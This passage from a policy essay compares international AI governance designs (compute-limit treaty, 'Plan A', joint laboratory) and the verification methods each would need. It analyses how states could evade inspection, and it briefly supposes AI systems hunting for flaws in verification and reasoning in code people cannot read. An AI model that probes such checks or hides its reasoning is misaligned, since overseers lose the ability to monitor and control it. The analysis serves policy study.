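| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned, with the same exceptions |

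The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU only asks for notice, and about a sixth of what Epoch estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. People could keep using today's models but could not train new ones like them.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspection within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Even at full speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Governments would update their register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

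The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would run the inspections. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its project. Sabotage would still be the last resort, but the threshold for it would be agreed, so every country would know when to expect it.

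Scher and colleagues include a clause that treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore avoid a problem that severely weakened the ban on biological weapons, because they would not have to guess why someone was training a large model.

Under this treaty, companies could still compete to sell existing models and build specialised ones, but the race for general capability would end. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that everyone would forgo some benefits, and that inspections might leak secrets. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks, and that leaders who understood the risk would agree. Since leaders don't yet see it that way, they suggest starting with transparency and adding the harder measures later.

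The draft also assumes that the most dangerous systems don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that if developers already had a model that could do much of AI research, inspectors would need to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. Judging by Anthropic's declaration in November 2026, the draft's assumption may no longer fully hold.

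The treaty's most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but can't see how to do without one. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, in five years 16 chips will do what takes nearly 4,000 today. That would take about two years at the sixteenfold annual rate that Scher later estimated for developers catching up with the leaders. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself.

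Governments would have to watch scientists to enforce such a ban, perhaps for decades, and could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it would leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a good answer to the worry about abuse, but it doesn't show that the ban would hold. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons to doubt that a permanent pause would last: agreements usually fall apart within years or decades, and a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to choose between risking a secret project and abandoning the treaty.

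### Going at the same pace

The forecasting group behind *AI 2027* has proposed a way to slow down without stopping. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tells a story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation and not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to it, sets out the main steps:

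1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and visible data centres, and expect to find 98.5 percent of them.
2. They move these chips to data centres that both countries inspect.
3. Companies go on developing AI there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time. They also publish their research.
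4. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising when AI is about as good as the best human experts. These systems work on alignment inside data centres that they can't leave.
5. Around 2040, if people are very sure that the systems are aligned, they give them control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes later still.

The threat behind the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada. The chips on each side would also stop working unless the other side kept sending them an encrypted message to continue.

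Plan A allows more competition than the treaty does. AI companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would still compete for customers, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would roughly double every year. But the plan would shrink the American lead. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the American share of the world's computing power at 80 percent before the deal and 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent. A president who had promised to stay ahead would find the deal hard to sign.

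China might not want the deal either. The AI Futures Project expects Beijing to accept because it is losing the AI race. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China already leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else, and may not think being eight months behind in AI is fatal. One of Plan A's creators replied in the comments that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to agree. This is reasonable, but the two governments may never feel they need a deal at the same time.

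The harder problem is that a failure of Plan A would become more dangerous the longer the plan ran. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, credits this objection to Tom Davidson, one of the three researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups. Under the plan, the world would stop improving its AI software around 2030 but keep making chips. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought warns that the extra chips would fuel an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid self-improvement) if one began. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

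Under Plan A, the threat of mutual destruction is meant to prevent cheating, but it may protect the cheat instead. Fear of nuclear retaliation keeps Russia from attacking the United States. But if the United States cheated on Plan A, China would have to attack American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return, so the same fear would discourage China from enforcing the agreement. Enforcement would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of both economies. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems decide when to strike, which might prevent hesitation but would give up a good deal of human command.

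It prefers, with some hesitation, the alternative of freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Nobody could then start a very fast explosion. One drawback is that smaller models may have to reason in an internal code that people can't read, while large models can reason in ordinary language that people can check. Another is that better software is easier to steal than a data centre. Still, adding chips later would be much easier than persuading countries to destroy them, which is a strong reason to begin with the freeze.

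Plan A also lacks a procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job from little data. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that countries would want to know the rules before they put their economies at a rival's mercy. The AI Futures Project replies that muddling through with good information would still be better than what exists now. That is probably true, but it leaves these decisions to whoever can make the more frightening threat.

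The philosopher William MacAskill, also at Forethought, proposed in 2026 that countries settle such questions at a global convention. Plan A would benefit from one. The timing would be difficult, because governments might not take the convention seriously before a breakthrough, and the country that made the breakthrough would have less reason to compromise afterwards.

Privacy is another weak point. *Is it Actually a Deal?* calculates that governments could have physical access to almost everything people do with AI. The plan guarantees full privacy for no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion would run without it. A Plan A author answered that the deal would still work with much more private use. But a commenter noted that the governments carrying out the plan could drop the privacy rules, since the threats that enforce the rest of the deal don't protect those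 rules.

### Building it together

Countries could also avoid a race by sharing one project. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member states would set up a highly secure laboratory, share its benefits, and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. As under the Baruch Plan, any large project outside the laboratory would break the rules. Companies could still compete to make narrow AI for particular jobs.

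A weaker version would be a joint laboratory without a monopoly on its field, like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It could pool money and attract good researchers to work on alignment, but the race would continue unless companies and governments closed their own projects.

A monopoly would be hard to command. If the United States and China each had a veto, the laboratory might be unable to act when a system misbehaved. If a majority could decide, either country could be outvoted on a critical decision. Hadshar and Davidson's objection to merging the Western laboratories applies even more strongly to a world monopoly, which would have no competitors.

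Supporters of a joint laboratory could argue that several governments that distrusted one another would watch each other more closely than a company's board watches its chief executive. For example, the laboratory could require officials from three countries to approve any change to a system's standing instructions. This might work well while the distrust lasted, but it would offer less protection if the governments agreed to use the system against everyone else.

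### What inspectors could see

Countries in a trust dilemma need confidence in one another, which they get through verification. No single method is reliable, so most proposals combine several in the hope that a cheat who gets past one will be caught by another.

Control would start with a register of who owns each chip and where it is, based on sales records and regular counts. Signed replies from a chip to a trusted computer could also help verify its location, because the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply.

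Satellites and power records are good for finding large sites. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts and could fit in a basement. Developers could scatter chips across many small sites, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model.

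Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing without learning trade secrets or reading customers' messages. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do this, in which devices called network taps would copy the data that passes between chips. The owner would keep the copies and give inspectors only a signed "hash" of each, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors would later pick some of the copies at random, and the owner would have to put them into a secure computer, which would check them against the hashes and report only whether the work was allowed.

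*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreements that countries could verify with existing hardware from those that would need new devices and a data centre that both sides had checked. Most of the ambitious designs are in the second group.

| Method | Where it stands | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Companies have sales records; no shared international register | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the register began |
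| Satellite and power data | In use today | Small sites, and what any site is working on |
| Inspection of data centres | Routine for nuclear plants and missiles; untried for AI under a treaty | Undeclared sites, and software that changes after the visit |
| Network taps and other attached devices | Designs and prototypes; perhaps one to two years from use | Chips without a device, and forbidden work that looks like permitted work |
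| Security functions in chips | Basic ones are common; none that a determined state couldn't defeat | Old chips, and chips whose keys someone has stolen |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Some national protection; no international scheme for AI | Loyal or frightened staff, and work that AI systems do alone |

Some cheating would go undetected. The AI Futures Project assumes that China hides 1.5 percent of its chips and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. It calculates that this hidden effort would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, which is one reason it wants to finish within ten or twenty years. A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that a secret project would struggle to stay undetected for that long. But the hidden project would need less time if better software leaked to it.

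### Why ideas are the hardest thing to check

Two researchers can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard, without a power station or anything else that satellites could detect. The experiments to test it may need only a few chips, far below any limit on training.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring people. They think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them, protect those who report violations, and gather intelligence on the rest. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. These inspections are sensible, but they would reveal a new method only if someone used it in a declared run, and a country saving the method for a secret run would have no reason to do that.

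Cheating on a research ban is hard to see. Plan A takes the opposite approach and has everyone publish their research. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the hope: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". No company could then quietly gain a lead from a dangerous idea. But publishing would also make cheating easy, because every government would have all the banned methods and a cheat could use them all at once.

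Automation makes verification even harder. It leaves fewer people to interview, and AI systems doing research may look much like AI systems answering customers, since both involve a trained model producing text. A device that only distinguishes training from use would not detect the research. The time to develop better checks is therefore before research is fully automated. The American think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways to verify them.

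### The automated laboratory under Plan A

Suppose that in 2040, with Plan A in force, an American laboratory finds the method for automating AI research and the American government decides to use it in secret. China's best chance of detecting this would be the random checks on records from the network taps. It would not see the idea itself, and power use would not change because the data centres already run at full capacity.

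How soon it found out would depend on how much computing power the project diverted and how many records inspectors checked. The table uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of the speed-up from extra chips, again for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. It assumes that each record covers the same amount of work and that inspectors recognise every false record they see.

| Share of computing diverted | Length of the explosion | Time to a 95% chance of detection, 100 checks a day | Same, 10 checks a day |
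|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 days | Less than a day | 3 days |
| 1% | 2 weeks | 3 days | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 10 weeks | 30 days | 10 months |

With 100 checks a day, China would probably find out in time however much the laboratory diverted, because a diversion small enough to be hard to spot would also be slow. With 10 checks a day, it would find out as the explosion ended or afterwards. Ten times as many inspectors would cost very little compared with the data centres, so this is one of the few problems in the subject that money could largely solve.

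Extra checks would still be useless if the automated research looked so much like ordinary customer use that inspectors did not recognise the false records. Forethought also warns that a cheat could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the verification system.

If the checks did work and China discovered a 1 percent diversion on the third day, it would have about twelve days left. It would first have to rule out an honest mistake, such as a clerical error. It could then demand an explanation, withhold the messages that keep American chips running, or destroy the data centres in Mongolia. Demanding an explanation would use up time, and if China took either of the other options, it would probably lose its own data centres in Canada.

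Even a successful strike might not take away what the project had learned. Astral Codex Ten says that outside connections would be so slow that copying the weights would take decades, and that guards would search everyone who left. A short description of the method would be much harder to contain. China would have stopped the training run without obtaining the method, and the United States would be ahead when both countries started to rebuild.

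Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the same laboratory would have far fewer chips to misuse, so everything would happen more slowly and China would have longer to respond. But the world would have spent those years without the more capable systems that Plan A relies on to solve alignment.

| Design | Possession | Command | Behavioural control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals try to stop anyone from keeping a decisive breakthrough; better security makes them more suspicious | Each state directs its own systems and decides alone when to attack | Little help, unless rivals happen to stop a reckless project |
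| Halt by treaty | Limits on chips and research aim to prevent new breakthroughs; existing weights stay where they are | The United States and China each have a veto over large training runs; nobody shares command of existing systems | More time for research, perhaps decades, but no guarantee of a solution |
| Managed pace (Plan A) | Inspectors guard the chips, while everyone shares the methods | Governments bargain case by case, with no agreed way to settle disputes | Confined systems and years of alignment work before superintelligence; very little time if the deal breaks down |
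| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | One institution holds the breakthrough, and a single theft could end the monopoly | Depends entirely on the laboratory's charter; the greatest concentration of power | No rival to hurry it, but also no second laboratory to notice its mistakes |
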